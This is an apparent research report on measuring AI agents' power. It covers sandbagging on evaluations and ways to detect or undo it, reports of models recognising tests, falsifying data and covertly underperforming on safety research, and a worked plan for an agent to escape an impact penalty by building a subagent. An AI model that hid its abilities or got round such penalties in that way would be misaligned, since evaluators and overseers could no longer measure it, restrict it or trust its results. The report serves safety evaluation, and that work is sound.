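Sandbagging is mainly a problem for low scores, because an agent can hide an ability but can hardly fake one. If the warehouse robot opens a locked door, it has shown that it can, barring luck or cheating, but if it doesn't, it may be unable to or may not have tried.

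### Which scores an agent can lower

An agent can lower a power score only if the score depends on something the agent did.

| Score | What it uses from the agent's behaviour | Can sandbagging lower it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact POWER or empowerment, on a model written from the environment alone | Nothing | No |
| Exact POWER or empowerment, on a model partly based on tests of the agent | Whatever the tests showed | Yes |
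| Suboptimal POWER | Which plans the agent seems to know | Yes |
| Effective empowerment | Recorded actions and what followed | Yes |
| Any score with a measured value of q, the chance that a person follows the agent's advice | How persuasive the agent was in tests | Yes |

The second row is easy to overlook. Suppose an evaluator watches the robot fail to open the door to bay C twenty times and so leaves bay C out of the model. The exact POWER at the junction is then 2/3 instead of 3/4. The calculation is correct, but the robot's behaviour determined which bays the model included.

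An agent can also lower its effective empowerment without failing at anything, simply by making the same choice on every test run.

### Why an agent might gain by looking weak

An evaluator who deploys only low-scoring agents gives any agent that wants to be deployed a reason to score low. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) models this situation as a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between actions with uncertain rewards, and works out what a perfectly rational agent would do.

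In their version, the agent takes 50 safety tests and earns between 0 and 90 points on each, with more points for more dangerous responses. Its goal is to earn as many points as possible. If its total reaches a limit, the evaluators shut it down or retrain it. If it stays below the limit, they release it, and it can keep earning points without supervision.

The agent's best action earns 78.4 points on average, and its worst earns 2.4. If the limit is 200 points and the agent can act freely for 1,000 steps after release, it can earn less than 200 points during the tests and about 78,400 afterwards (calculated here). In the simulations, the best policy was to hold back during the tests, and it did so sooner and more consistently when the limit was stricter.

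Dyer and colleagues then tried to tell this agent apart from one that always takes the weakest action because it can do no better. Their test compares how likely each agent would be to produce a given sequence of scores. With a limit of 500 points, the test distinguished the two agents almost perfectly, however long the agent would be free after release. With a limit of 100, it was almost useless once the agent would be free for 100 steps.

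A strict limit therefore makes deliberate underperformance harder to detect, because an agent has to behave almost exactly like an incapable one to pass. It also fails harmless agents, since even one that always took the weakest action would reach the limit of 100 in about 55% of runs (calculated here).

These results come from a small simulated problem in which the evaluator knows exactly how a hiding agent would behave. Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that an advanced agent might anticipate the test and hide in more sophisticated ways. They suggest keeping the agent from knowing how strict the limit is, or how long it could act freely afterwards. That would be difficult if a regulator published the threshold for certification.

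### Scoring worse than a guesser

Psychologists can detect some faked symptoms without knowing anything about the person's motives. They ask multiple-choice questions, because someone who knows nothing will still get some right by luck. On 100 questions with four choices each, a guesser gets 25 right on average and would score 10 or lower only about once in 7,300 attempts (calculated here). Someone who scores 10 has therefore probably recognised many of the right answers and avoided them.

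This test, known as symptom validity testing, rarely gives false alarms but misses most people who are faking. A model that knows 90 answers but gives only 40 looks mediocre. Even if the model aimed for 20% correct, slightly worse than guessing, an evaluator would need about 675 questions for the expected shortfall below chance to reach three standard deviations (calculated here).

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested the idea on three small language models. Each question had ten options, so guessing gives 10%. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects under four kinds of instruction, or 24,000 answers in total. When Cacioli told the models to underperform, none of the 12 combinations of model and subject fell below chance, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

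Two of the three models had largely ignored the instruction to underperform, so their results are weak evidence of whether the test would catch a model that was hiding something. Given a different instruction, both scored far below chance in most subjects, and one scored 2.4% in economics. They could recognise right answers and avoid them, but being told to underperform didn't make them do it. Cacioli notes that larger models might respond differently. For now, a score above chance is poor evidence that a model was trying.

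To use this test on a power score, an evaluator needs to know what an agent would score by choosing blindly. Suppose the evaluator gives the robot at the junction 100 goals, one at a time. Each goal gives the three bays random values between 0 and 1, which the robot can see, and the evaluator records the value of the bay the robot enters. A robot that always picks the best bay averages 0.75, which is the junction's exact POWER. A robot that ignores the values averages 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.029.

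An average of 0.4 would be about 3.5 standard errors below blind choice, making it as suspicious as 10 right answers out of 100 (calculated here). A robot that scored this low would almost certainly be using the values to avoid good bays. Exact POWER can't fall below 0.5 in this world, so an estimate of 0.4 is a warning sign, though an evaluator who assumed that lower was always safer would find it especially reassuring.

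The robot might also have taken 1 to be the worst value on the scale. The evaluator can check by asking it to enter the worst bay. If it enters the best one, it has probably misread the scale.

No similar check works for effective empowerment. Its true value can't be below zero, and a robot that chose among the bays at random would score 1.58 bits, the maximum. A capable robot with a single purpose would normally score less than that, so a score below a random agent's doesn't suggest that the robot is hiding anything.

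The test also doesn't work for most open-ended tasks. An agent clicking at random on a website would almost never complete an order, so the score expected by chance is close to zero and no agent can score far below it. The evaluator would have to add choices with known odds, such as four equally plausible links, only one of which leads to the right page.

### An auditing game with five models

Experienced evaluators can look at much more than a total score. Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested how well this helps them detect deliberate underperformance by dividing researchers into two teams. A red team prepared five models, training two to underperform on at least one test. It left the other three able to do their best, though it could give them odd habits to confuse the investigators. A blue team of three or four people then had to work out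 which models were underperforming.

The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models. The table shows the blue team's estimate of how likely each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | Was it underperforming? | Without training | With training |
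|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that only Cedar should be deployed, although Cedar underperformed on more tests than any other model. It was most suspicious of Yew, which was functionally the same as a weak model the blue team already had as a trusted reference.

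Five models are too few to estimate an error rate. Guessing by coin toss would get at most one of the five right about 19% of the time (this report's calculation). The blue team also had to give extreme probabilities to win, so it probably overstated its confidence. In an earlier trial with simpler models, it identified one of the two underperforming models and flagged none of the others.

The game was deliberately hard because the red team was trying to win. Taylor and colleagues think its assumptions are probably too pessimistic for today's systems, but those assumptions fit a developer who wants to deceive an outside evaluator. But the tests had clear right answers, and sandbagging may be harder to notice on open-ended tasks, which are the source of most recordings used to estimate effective empowerment.

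### Recovering the ability

The most useful result of the game was that training an underperforming model on a single correct demonstration of a task restored its full performance on that task. This worked for Cedar during the game and for Oak in a later analysis. The blue team had run out of time to try it on Oak's task.

The same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging. Baobab, for example, gained 10 percentage points on a set of difficult science questions, which kept the blue team suspicious of it. Oak gained about 35 points on the hacking task where it was sandbagging, although sandbagging had lowered its score by only 13. Most models became almost perfect at noughts and crosses, because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves. An improvement after training therefore doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging or show by how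 much.

Some of the increase in the power score after training may be new ability that the training taught. This matters less to an evaluator who first measured a low score than it did to the blue team, because the evaluator needs to know how much the agent can do. The evaluator can use the higher score without deciding why the first one was low.

The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* describes a later experiment on recovering hidden ability when the evaluators are weaker than the model. One team trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible wrong answers in up to 90% of cases. Another team tried to undo this with help from much weaker models and ten verified answers. Training the model to imitate a weaker one and then rewarding good answers recovered 88–99% of its full performance in maths, science and programming, but rewards alone almost always failed. An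 evaluator who had tried only rewards might have concluded that the model had no hidden ability, so a failed attempt to recover ability isn't strong evidence that the model lacks it.

An evaluator can also change the model's internal workings. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, studied four open models prompted to answer wrongly. They switched off a small share of each model's attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text. Switching off heads chosen by how their connections changed during sandbagging recovered more ability than switching off heads chosen at random, in all 16 combinations of model and selection method. Accuracy on honest answers fell by at most 1.25 percentage points.

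The heads were chosen by comparing each model's activity when it answered honestly with its activity when it sandbagged. That comparison requires knowing which recordings are honest, and nobody would know this in advance if a model began to sandbag on its own. Both approaches also require access to the model's weights, which many outside evaluators don't have.

Training has another limit as a check on power scores, because someone has to know what a good performance looks like. An evaluator who can demonstrate how to log in to a website still can't demonstrate a way of gaining access that only the agent has discovered. In the auditing game, training on one kind of task also didn't reliably restore performance on others, so an evaluator can't assume that training an agent to log in will reveal everything else it is hiding.

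### What developers reported in 2026

AI companies discuss sandbagging in the system cards they publish about a model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) states that a model's actions alone can't show conclusively whether a poor result was deliberate. An estimate of effective empowerment has the same limitation, because it uses only the agent's actions and the text that followed.

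Evaluators can often learn more by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. But when OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, the model could evade monitors designed to catch sandbagging. These tests do not show that Astra hides its ability without being told to.

A model that underperforms only in tests must also be able to recognise them. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such signs in 41.1% of Astra's runs at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. These figures may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

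A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. When OpenAI excluded the coding tasks in which either model seemed to suspect a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags for misbehaviour than Sol. Apollo saw little misbehaviour from Astra, but concluded that this was not substantial evidence either way because the rates of test awareness were high and its testing period was short.

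Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report raises similar concerns about the company's own models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. It says that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that a model might sandbag to avoid behaving dishonestly, to improve its chances of deployment, or to reduce the monitoring it faces. The first motive is much less worrying than the others, but any of them would make a power score too low.

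Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports no new concerning alignment properties. Such findings can become outdated within months. By November, OpenAI had published a card for newer models, which Mowshowitz reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

### Whether models sandbag on their own

Niyigaba and colleagues distinguish sandbagging that developers induce, through instructions or training, from sandbagging that a model initiates. The auditing game, Cacioli's study and both experiments on recovering ability used induced sandbagging. They show what evaluators could miss, but not how often models hide abilities without being told or trained to.

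There are good reasons to doubt that models often underperform deliberately. A model would need a motive to look weak, recognise the test, work out what the evaluator was measuring and hide its ability consistently. Many low scores also have simpler explanations, such as poor prompts or missing tools. Taylor and colleagues themselves say that current models may be unlikely to evade even basic monitoring.

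Niyigaba and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which models deliberately underperformed in controlled settings without being explicitly told to. In a simulated research task that Apollo ran, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. Falsifying data is another way for a model to do worse work than it could, though it isn't the same as hiding an ability.

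The UK AI Security Institute found no cases of Astra sabotaging safety research unprompted. Two months later, *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) drew attention to a report that Astra had done so covertly. Mowshowitz explains that checking for this had seemed "silly and paranoid" because even a misaligned AI would have no obvious reason to want future AIs in general to be unsafe, and its written reasoning would surely reveal the sabotage.

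Both findings can be right, because the institute's tests were simulations that covered a narrow range of behaviour. If the later report is accurate, it is no longer reasonable to assume that models underperform only when someone makes them. But that report concerns research tasks, and a model that does poor safety research may still do its best on a test of what it can access or control.

An evaluator can look for spontaneous sandbagging by changing only what the agent is told about the consequences of the test. For example, an agent might complete a task in 30% of 200 runs when told that success will lead to restrictions, and in 45% of another 200 runs when told that nothing depends on the result. The difference is about three standard errors, and a lack of ability wouldn't explain it. The evaluator should also try other changes of wording, because the blue team found that even unrelated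 prompts could raise the scores of models that weren't hiding anything. If the scores don't change, the agent may be doing its best, or it may not believe the stated consequences.

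## Scoring an agent that was trained to keep its score low

Developers can lower an agent's power score by rewarding the agent in training for having little power. The agent doesn't have to deceive anyone to get this low score, and it may score low however the evaluator words the instructions. The evaluator still has to find out whether training removed the danger or left it somewhere the score doesn't measure.

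### Penalising changes in ability

Turner developed one method of this kind, attainable utility preservation (AUP), for tasks with incomplete instructions. He told AXRP that a designer might ask for widgets without telling the agent not to break things or interfere with others.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, therefore subtract a penalty from the reward for the task. The penalty depends on how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals, called auxiliary goals:

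penalty(s, a) = the sum, over auxiliary goals i, of | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing) |

reward after penalty = task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / [sum of Qᵢ(s, nothing)]

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Qᵢ(s, nothing) is the same total if it does nothing for one step first. The number λ sets how strict the penalty is.

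Suppose the warehouse robot earns a reward of 1 for delivering a box and can deliver it in three ways. The table lists made-up attainable values for three auxiliary goals, with λ set to 0.67.

| | Do nothing | Use the corridor | Take the master key | Force the office door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep the floor | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Sort the parcels | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Inspect the office | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
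| Penalty | 0 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Reward after penalty | 0 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The robot does best by using the corridor, although nobody told it to leave the key and the door alone. The auxiliary goals can be random, because an action that affects many of them probably also affects the goal the designers should have given. If an agent keeps the auxiliary goals attainable, its designers can therefore still correct a mistake.

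AUP also keeps something very like a power score low. Dividing the penalty by the number of auxiliary goals gives an upper limit on how much an action can change the agent's average attainable value. The key doubles that average, from 0.4 to 0.8. Forcing the door lowers it to 0.3 because the robot damages a wheel, and AUP penalises that decrease too.

Turner and colleagues argue that penalising only losses in an agent's ability to achieve goals would be a mistake. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, an agent that hides from its operators becomes more able to achieve nearly every goal than if it had done nothing, and the penalty should include that gain. They also mention an earlier proposal to minimise empowerment directly, but object that empowerment depends too much on how the designer encodes the actions.

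At each step, AUP compares the agent's action with doing nothing at that step. Comparing with the starting state instead would penalise the agent for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. Comparing with a world in which the agent had never acted could reward it for undoing its own work. For example, a robot that earns a reward for saving a vase from a conveyor belt might then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the robot.

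A one-step comparison can miss delayed effects. If an agent has two steps to disable its off-switch, it can do nothing at the first and still disable the switch at the second. With a discount factor of 0.996, the penalty for disabling the switch at the first step could then be 1 instead of 250 (calculated here from their formula). Predicting several steps ahead fixes this by comparing what happens if the agent acts and then does nothing with what happens if it does nothing throughout.

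### Results in small worlds

Turner and colleagues tried AUP in five small grid worlds, each with one side effect to avoid. They used 30 random auxiliary goals by default but found that five were enough.

| Version | Worlds passed | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2 of 5 | Wedged a crate in a corner, bumped into a person, disabled the off-switch |
| Full AUP, planning nine steps ahead | 5 of 5 | None |
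| AUP learned by trial and error | 4 of 5 | Disabled the off-switch |
| Compares with the starting state | 3 of 5 | Disabled the off-switch, stopped a pallet on its way to a person |
| Compares with never having acted | 4 of 5 | Put the vase back on the belt |
| Penalises only losses | 4 of 5 | Disabled the off-switch |

The planning agents had perfect models of their worlds. When λ, which sets how strict the penalty is, was above 1, the agent that learned by trial and error never reached its goal. Reaching it ended the run and made every auxiliary goal unattainable, so the penalty was larger than the reward.

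In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved on to four tasks in SafeLife, a set of large, randomly generated worlds. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. Using only one random auxiliary goal, the agent completed its task and avoided many side effects, with what they call modest overhead. That is a surprisingly good result for a penalty that contains no information about which side effects matter. But these agents were small by today's standards and acted in simulated grids, and the tests didn't include building another agent.

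### Handing the task to a second robot

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2012 paper on Oracle AI, argued in a series of online posts that an agent could keep its AUP penalty low while another system gained the power that the penalty was meant to prevent. He calls the other system a subagent, meaning one that the agent builds or starts and that acts towards the agent's goal.

In one of his examples, a robot earns a reward when any robot presses a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Any robot that touches one of the glowing squares in alcoves along the way can teleport from then on. The only auxiliary goal is for the first robot to stand on a red button, which it can reach only by teleporting. AUP penalises the first robot for moving towards a glowing square, which makes the red button more attainable, and also for moving away, which makes it less attainable.

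The robot starts two moves from a glowing square. If it works alone under a strict penalty, it zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest one. This is what the designers wanted. But if it has parts to hand, it can do better:

1. It builds a second robot beside it without moving any nearer to a glowing square or further away.
2. It programs the second robot to press the blue button and take no further orders.
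3. It switches the second robot on and from then on does nothing.
4. The second robot touches a glowing square, teleports to the blue button and presses it.

The table gives figures for both robots, calculated for this report assuming a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 for the red button and a world of 1,000 squares.

| Moment | First robot's attainable value for the red button | Squares the second robot can reach in one turn |
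|---|---|---|
| Before building | 0.73 | No second robot |
| Second robot switched on | 0.73 | At most 9 |
| Second robot has touched a glowing square | 0.73 | 1,000 |

The first robot could still walk to a glowing square and teleport to the red button as quickly as before. Its measured ability stays constant, so it never receives a penalty. Meanwhile, the second robot's one-step empowerment rises from at most 3.2 bits to about 10.

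A second robot would often affect the auxiliary goals, which makes the trick harder. Armstrong's answer is for the first robot to limit itself through the second robot's program. Suppose, using invented numbers, that some auxiliary goal has an attainable value of 0.4 without the second robot, which could raise it to 0.9 by helping or cut it to 0.1 by interfering. If the second robot is programmed to help with probability 3/8 and interfere otherwise, the expected value is still exactly 0.4. It helps or interferes only if the first robot starts pursuing that goal. Since the first robot never does, the second can work on the task.

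Armstrong designed these plans by hand for very small worlds. They show that the loophole exists, but they aren't evidence that a trained agent would find it. In a more complex world, the first robot would have to balance many auxiliary goals and avoid penalties at every stage of building. Armstrong expects a superintelligent agent to manage this, but he has no general proof for the building stage.

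The second robot isn't essential either. If an auxiliary goal makes a robot avoid squares near a button, the robot can lock its wheels so it can't turn, and then roll straight past. Its ability to reach the button never rises, because it has given up the choice of stopping there.

### Attempts to repair the penalty

Changing the comparison helps with part of the problem. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* points out that once the first robot does nothing forever, comparing its action with doing nothing gives a score of zero under every possible penalty. A commenter replies that the comparison should run several steps ahead. This in effect compares the actual world with one in which the first robot stopped acting just before it created the second. Under this rule the second robot can't press the red button, but it can still learn to teleport. The limit was meant to apply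 to what the first robot could do, but it now applies only to what the second robot does, so the second robot's power can still grow.

Another fix is to define the auxiliary goals by what happens in the world, so that pressing the red button counts no matter who does it. The same commenter suggests a goal that rewards every state except the one before the second robot existed, which would penalise creating the robot without anyone having to recognise it as a subagent. One reply is that the agent must act to be useful, and every useful action may carry some penalty. Building a second robot with fine control over the auxiliary goals could be the option with the lowest penalty.

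Designers could instead add the second robot's abilities to the first one's, but they would need a rule for what to include. Armstrong asks how such a rule would treat a boulder rolling past the red button. The boulder's momentum keeps it from turning aside, just as a fixed program would keep a robot from doing so. Counting the abilities of everything in the world avoids the question, but it means counting people's abilities too. A reader of Armstrong's posts observed that the agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals.

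Turner proposed replacing the auxiliary goals with the agent's main goal and penalising the agent for becoming better able to achieve it. An agent would then have little reason to build a powerful helper that made it no better at its own goal. Armstrong found a way round this as well. The first robot programs the second to hold the first back for one turn if building finishes on time, and to start work at once if building finishes a turn late. Building for a turn and pausing for a turn then have the same expected result, so building incurs no penalty. Turner largely agreed with Armstrong that the underlying weakness is that an agent can restrict its own future actions.

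Heitzig and Potham measure people's power, so they don't have to decide which machine did what. If the second robot takes over places people need, those people's attainable values fall regardless of who built it. But if the model omits the second robot, or assumes it will only press the blue button, people's power looks unchanged until the robot does something else.

### Where the agent ends

A score computed for one agent can include abilities outside its body, as long as the agent can direct them. If the first robot could order the second to the red button, the first robot's attainable value would rise, because giving the order would be one of its options. The score leaves out the abilities that the agent can no longer direct.

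| Where the ability is | Does the first agent's score count it? |
|---|---|
| A tool the agent can use | Yes, if the world model includes the tool |
| A copy that obeys the agent | Yes, if the model includes the orders it could give |
| A copy with the same goal that takes no orders | No, once the copy is running |
| A person or another agent doing a job for it | Only as far as the agent can still change what they do |

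These answers assume that the goals used to compute the score are about the world rather than the agent itself. With a goal such as "this robot stands on the red button", the score leaves out most of what a copy of the robot can do, even if the copy is obedient.

The score also depends on when the evaluator computes it. Before the handover, exact POWER counts everything the first robot could achieve by building a second one, provided the model includes the parts and the goals concern the world. Training can't lower that figure. After the handover, the score may be low and correct, because the first robot can do very little. An evaluator should therefore compute the score for the state in which the agent starts work, and list every system the agent has started or instructed since then.

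### When the score is the target

Any measure becomes weaker evidence once people select or train for it, even if no subagents are involved. Suppose a developer makes 100 versions of an agent, all with an effective empowerment of 0.40 bits, estimates each with a typical error of 0.03 bits, and keeps the version with the lowest estimate. That estimate will average about 0.32 bits (calculated here), although the version is no different from the rest. A new estimate from fresh recordings would be about 0.40 bits.

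Training can also lower effective empowerment by teaching the agent to make the same choice every time. Testing the agent with a wider range of goals might reveal this. Neither new recordings nor new goals would help with Armstrong's robot, because both would confirm that it can do very little.

Training an agent to keep its score low can make a low score much weaker evidence of safety. As an invented example, suppose 10% of agents are dangerous, and that without such training 5% of the dangerous agents and 50% of the safe ones score low. An agent with a low score then has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If the training raises the share scoring low to 60% of dangerous agents and 95% of safe ones, without making any agent safer, that chance is about 7%.

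Training might make some agents safer. If it halved the share of dangerous agents to 5%, an agent with a low score would have about a 3% chance of being dangerous. But the developer would need other evidence that training had done this, because agents that had only learned to score low would get the same scores.

### The case for using a penalty anyway

AUP can still be useful for training an agent. Turner's thesis presents it as a way to limit an agent's impact and power-seeking when nobody has fully solved the problem of giving the agent the right goals. A penalty can do that by removing some of the incentive to gain power, even if nobody treats the resulting score as proof of safety. Experiments in grid worlds and SafeLife support this use because the researchers judged success by the side effects they saw, not by the size of the penalty.

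Developers can also start with a strict penalty and relax it until the agent becomes useful, which lowers the risk of starting out too permissive. Armstrong was surprised that part of AUP still worked against his subagent attack. When the agent is compared with a world in which it never acted, a subagent doesn't help it escape a penalty for *losing* ability, so this penalty can still discourage some kinds of damage. Turner estimated a 65% chance that some version of AUP solves side effects for a very wide range of real-world tasks, but only for agents less capable than people.

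Two proposals apply the idea in newer settings, though neither trains a language model agent to lower a power score. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi) makes a version of AUP based on the agent's beliefs one of five ranked objectives, and proves theorems about agents that follow them. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies the penalty to language model agents as they select actions, not during training. It replaces attainable values with scores from overseers, such as smaller models, and penalises an action according to how far its scores differ from those of a cautious default.

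Their system tightens the penalty after each bad outcome and relaxes it after each acceptable one, which keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes close to a chosen target. In tests on software tasks, weaker overseers held back a stronger agent that the researchers had set up to misbehave. The guarantee covers only outcomes that someone observes and counts as bad, so if an agent started a subagent whose damage nobody noticed, the system would keep relaxing the penalty.

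## What a low score can contribute to a safety case

A developer who trains an agent to have a low power score still has to show that the agent is safe enough to use. In several industries, developers do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and developers are supposed to keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until they retire the system. A low power score can serve as evidence in a safety case, but how much it adds depends on what the developer claims.

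### Claims, arguments and evidence

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, sketch a safety case for the risk that an AI system helps people carry out cyberattacks. It consists of claims, evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. The main claim is too vague to test, so they break it down into more specific ones:

1. The system poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
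2. It can't give attackers significant help in any of the ways on a list, such as helping someone without technical skills find weaknesses in a country's infrastructure.
3. It does badly at proxy tasks, which are safe tests that stand in for the real thing, such as capture-the-flag exercises.
4. It scored below a set threshold on those tasks.

Each step down the list needs a supporting claim. The set of attacks must cover the ones that matter, the proxy tasks must resemble real attacks, and the testers must have seen the best the system could do. Goemans and colleagues also record defeaters, or reasons the evidence might not support a claim. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the system does badly at. An evaluator computing a power score could likewise choose goals that the system does badly at.

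In a safety case, the six premises needed to infer safety from a low score would each be a supporting claim with its own defeaters. Writing the premises down shows a reviewer where to look for mistakes, but it doesn't make the premises true, and Goemans and colleagues say that their template doesn't guarantee safety.

### Inability and control

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) divide arguments that AI systems are safe into four types, which they illustrate by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond.

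| Argument | Claim about the AI system | Why the robber won't steal the diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | It couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | The robber is an infant |
| Control | It couldn't cause one with the current restrictions in place | The robber is in jail |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause one but won't | The robber doesn't steal |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser says it is safe | The head of the security service says the diamond is secure |

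An inability argument has to hold without any safeguards. Clymer and colleagues imagine the system running on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power.

Many low scores belong in a control argument rather than an inability argument because they depend on restrictions. Like the robber in jail, the warehouse robot in bay B is confined by a locked door, which is why its POWER is 1/2. Its score supports a control argument only while the door stays locked.

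To use exact POWER in an inability argument, the evaluator would have to remove the restrictions from the world model. An agent that can message anyone would then probably score very high, because exact POWER assumes perfect play and some sequence of messages could achieve a great deal. Scores estimated from behaviour fit an inability argument better because they can reflect a lack of skill, but they depend on good elicitation and on the agent not sandbagging.

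Inability arguments may not remain useful for long. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rely on them but later ones will not, because systems will eventually have dangerous abilities. Clymer and colleagues give tests of dangerous abilities their top rating for practicality and for how strong the evidence can be, but their lowest for how well the method will work as systems improve. They think a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities.

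### What developers use instead

OpenAI published guidelines on safety cases for training on 29 September 2026. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, and apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists many of the guidelines' headings, including tests of alignment, reviews of training data and approval by senior leaders.

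Neither account mentions a formal power score. Both are summaries, so the full guidelines could still contain one, but nothing in either summary suggests that OpenAI relies on one. Goemans and colleagues use evidence from hacking tasks instead. Some developer may use power scores internally, but anyone who receives one in a safety case shouldn't assume that using them is established practice.

By November, OpenAI was using safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection and explains that the company relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. That month it also signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will assess:

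- Training didn't reward models for working against their developers.
- Strong tests don't provoke such behaviour.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- Their reasoning would give it away.

These claims concern what models do and whether people would notice. A low power score wouldn't establish any of them, because it doesn't measure what an agent is inclined to do.

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has proposed setting limits on AI capabilities using a different measure, perplexity, in combination with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Effective empowerment, by contrast,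 rose when agents reasoned step by step, but it is also hard to compare across test setups.

### A claim that a low score can support

"The agent is safe" covers every kind of harm, wherever and however people use the agent. A power calculation can support a much narrower claim:

*In this model, for these goals, at this horizon and with this elicitation, the attainable value is at most x.*

For the warehouse robot, the evaluator might claim that no policy in the model gives it more than a 0.1% chance of flooding the town within 10,000 steps. The table lists what the evaluator should state alongside this claim.

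| Part of the claim | What to state | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| This model | The actions, barriers and people it includes, and its date | Someone gives the robot a badge that isn't in the model |
| These goals | The harmful outcomes it covers | The robot starts a fire, which isn't on the list |
| This horizon | The number of steps, and how long they take | The flood begins after the last step |
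| This elicitation | The prompts, tools and training used in any tests | Better tools reveal a new ability |
| At most x | Whether x comes from a calculation or from test results | A bug in the calculation, or too few tests |

A developer may already have a definition of severe harm that can help with the list of harms. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

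If x comes from an exact calculation, it covers every policy in the model. Elicitation then matters only if the evaluator used tests to build the model, for example to decide which doors the robot can open. If x comes from test results alone, it describes only the agent and setup tested. If the agent fails all 300 independent attempts at a harmful task, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its success rate in that setup is below 1% (calculated here), but a different prompt might produce a much higher rate.

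The evaluator also has to allow for the chance that the assumptions are wrong. Let p be that chance, and suppose that, in the worst case, the agent could then cause the harm with certainty. The overall limit is

(1 − p) × x + p

With p at 5% and x at 0.1%, the overall limit is about 5.1%. Lowering x to one in a million reduces the limit only to 5.0%, so a more precise calculation is almost worthless, and the evaluator would do better to check the assumptions.

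Goemans and colleagues avoid numerical risk thresholds for a similar reason. They argue that such thresholds would suggest more rigour than current methods can provide. Clymer and colleagues are more willing to use numbers, and give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe. A number can still be useful if it comes with an honest estimate of p, but p will often be a matter of judgement.

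Clymer and colleagues also recommend that outside experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. They draw on an inquiry into the crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft, which raised the concern that reviewers may not notice when a safety case leaves out important dangers. For a power score, the risk case could begin with the options missing from the world model.

### Carrying a result over to a new environment

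A claim about one model doesn't automatically apply to the environment where the agent will work. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) studies a related question, when an agent that shuts down in one environment will also shut down in a similar one. Because that question is about what the agent does and a power score measures how much it could do, the answer doesn't show that a low score will carry over.

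Their first theorem covers agents that pursue a known reward almost as well as possible. Suppose every agent within ε of the best possible total reward shuts down within N steps on average, wherever it starts. In a similar enough environment, every agent within ε/2 of the best total shuts down within N + 1 steps on average. The theorem has two main conditions:

- The environments must be very close. Every state in one needs a counterpart in the other with similar rewards and similar consequences, including the consequences of later actions.
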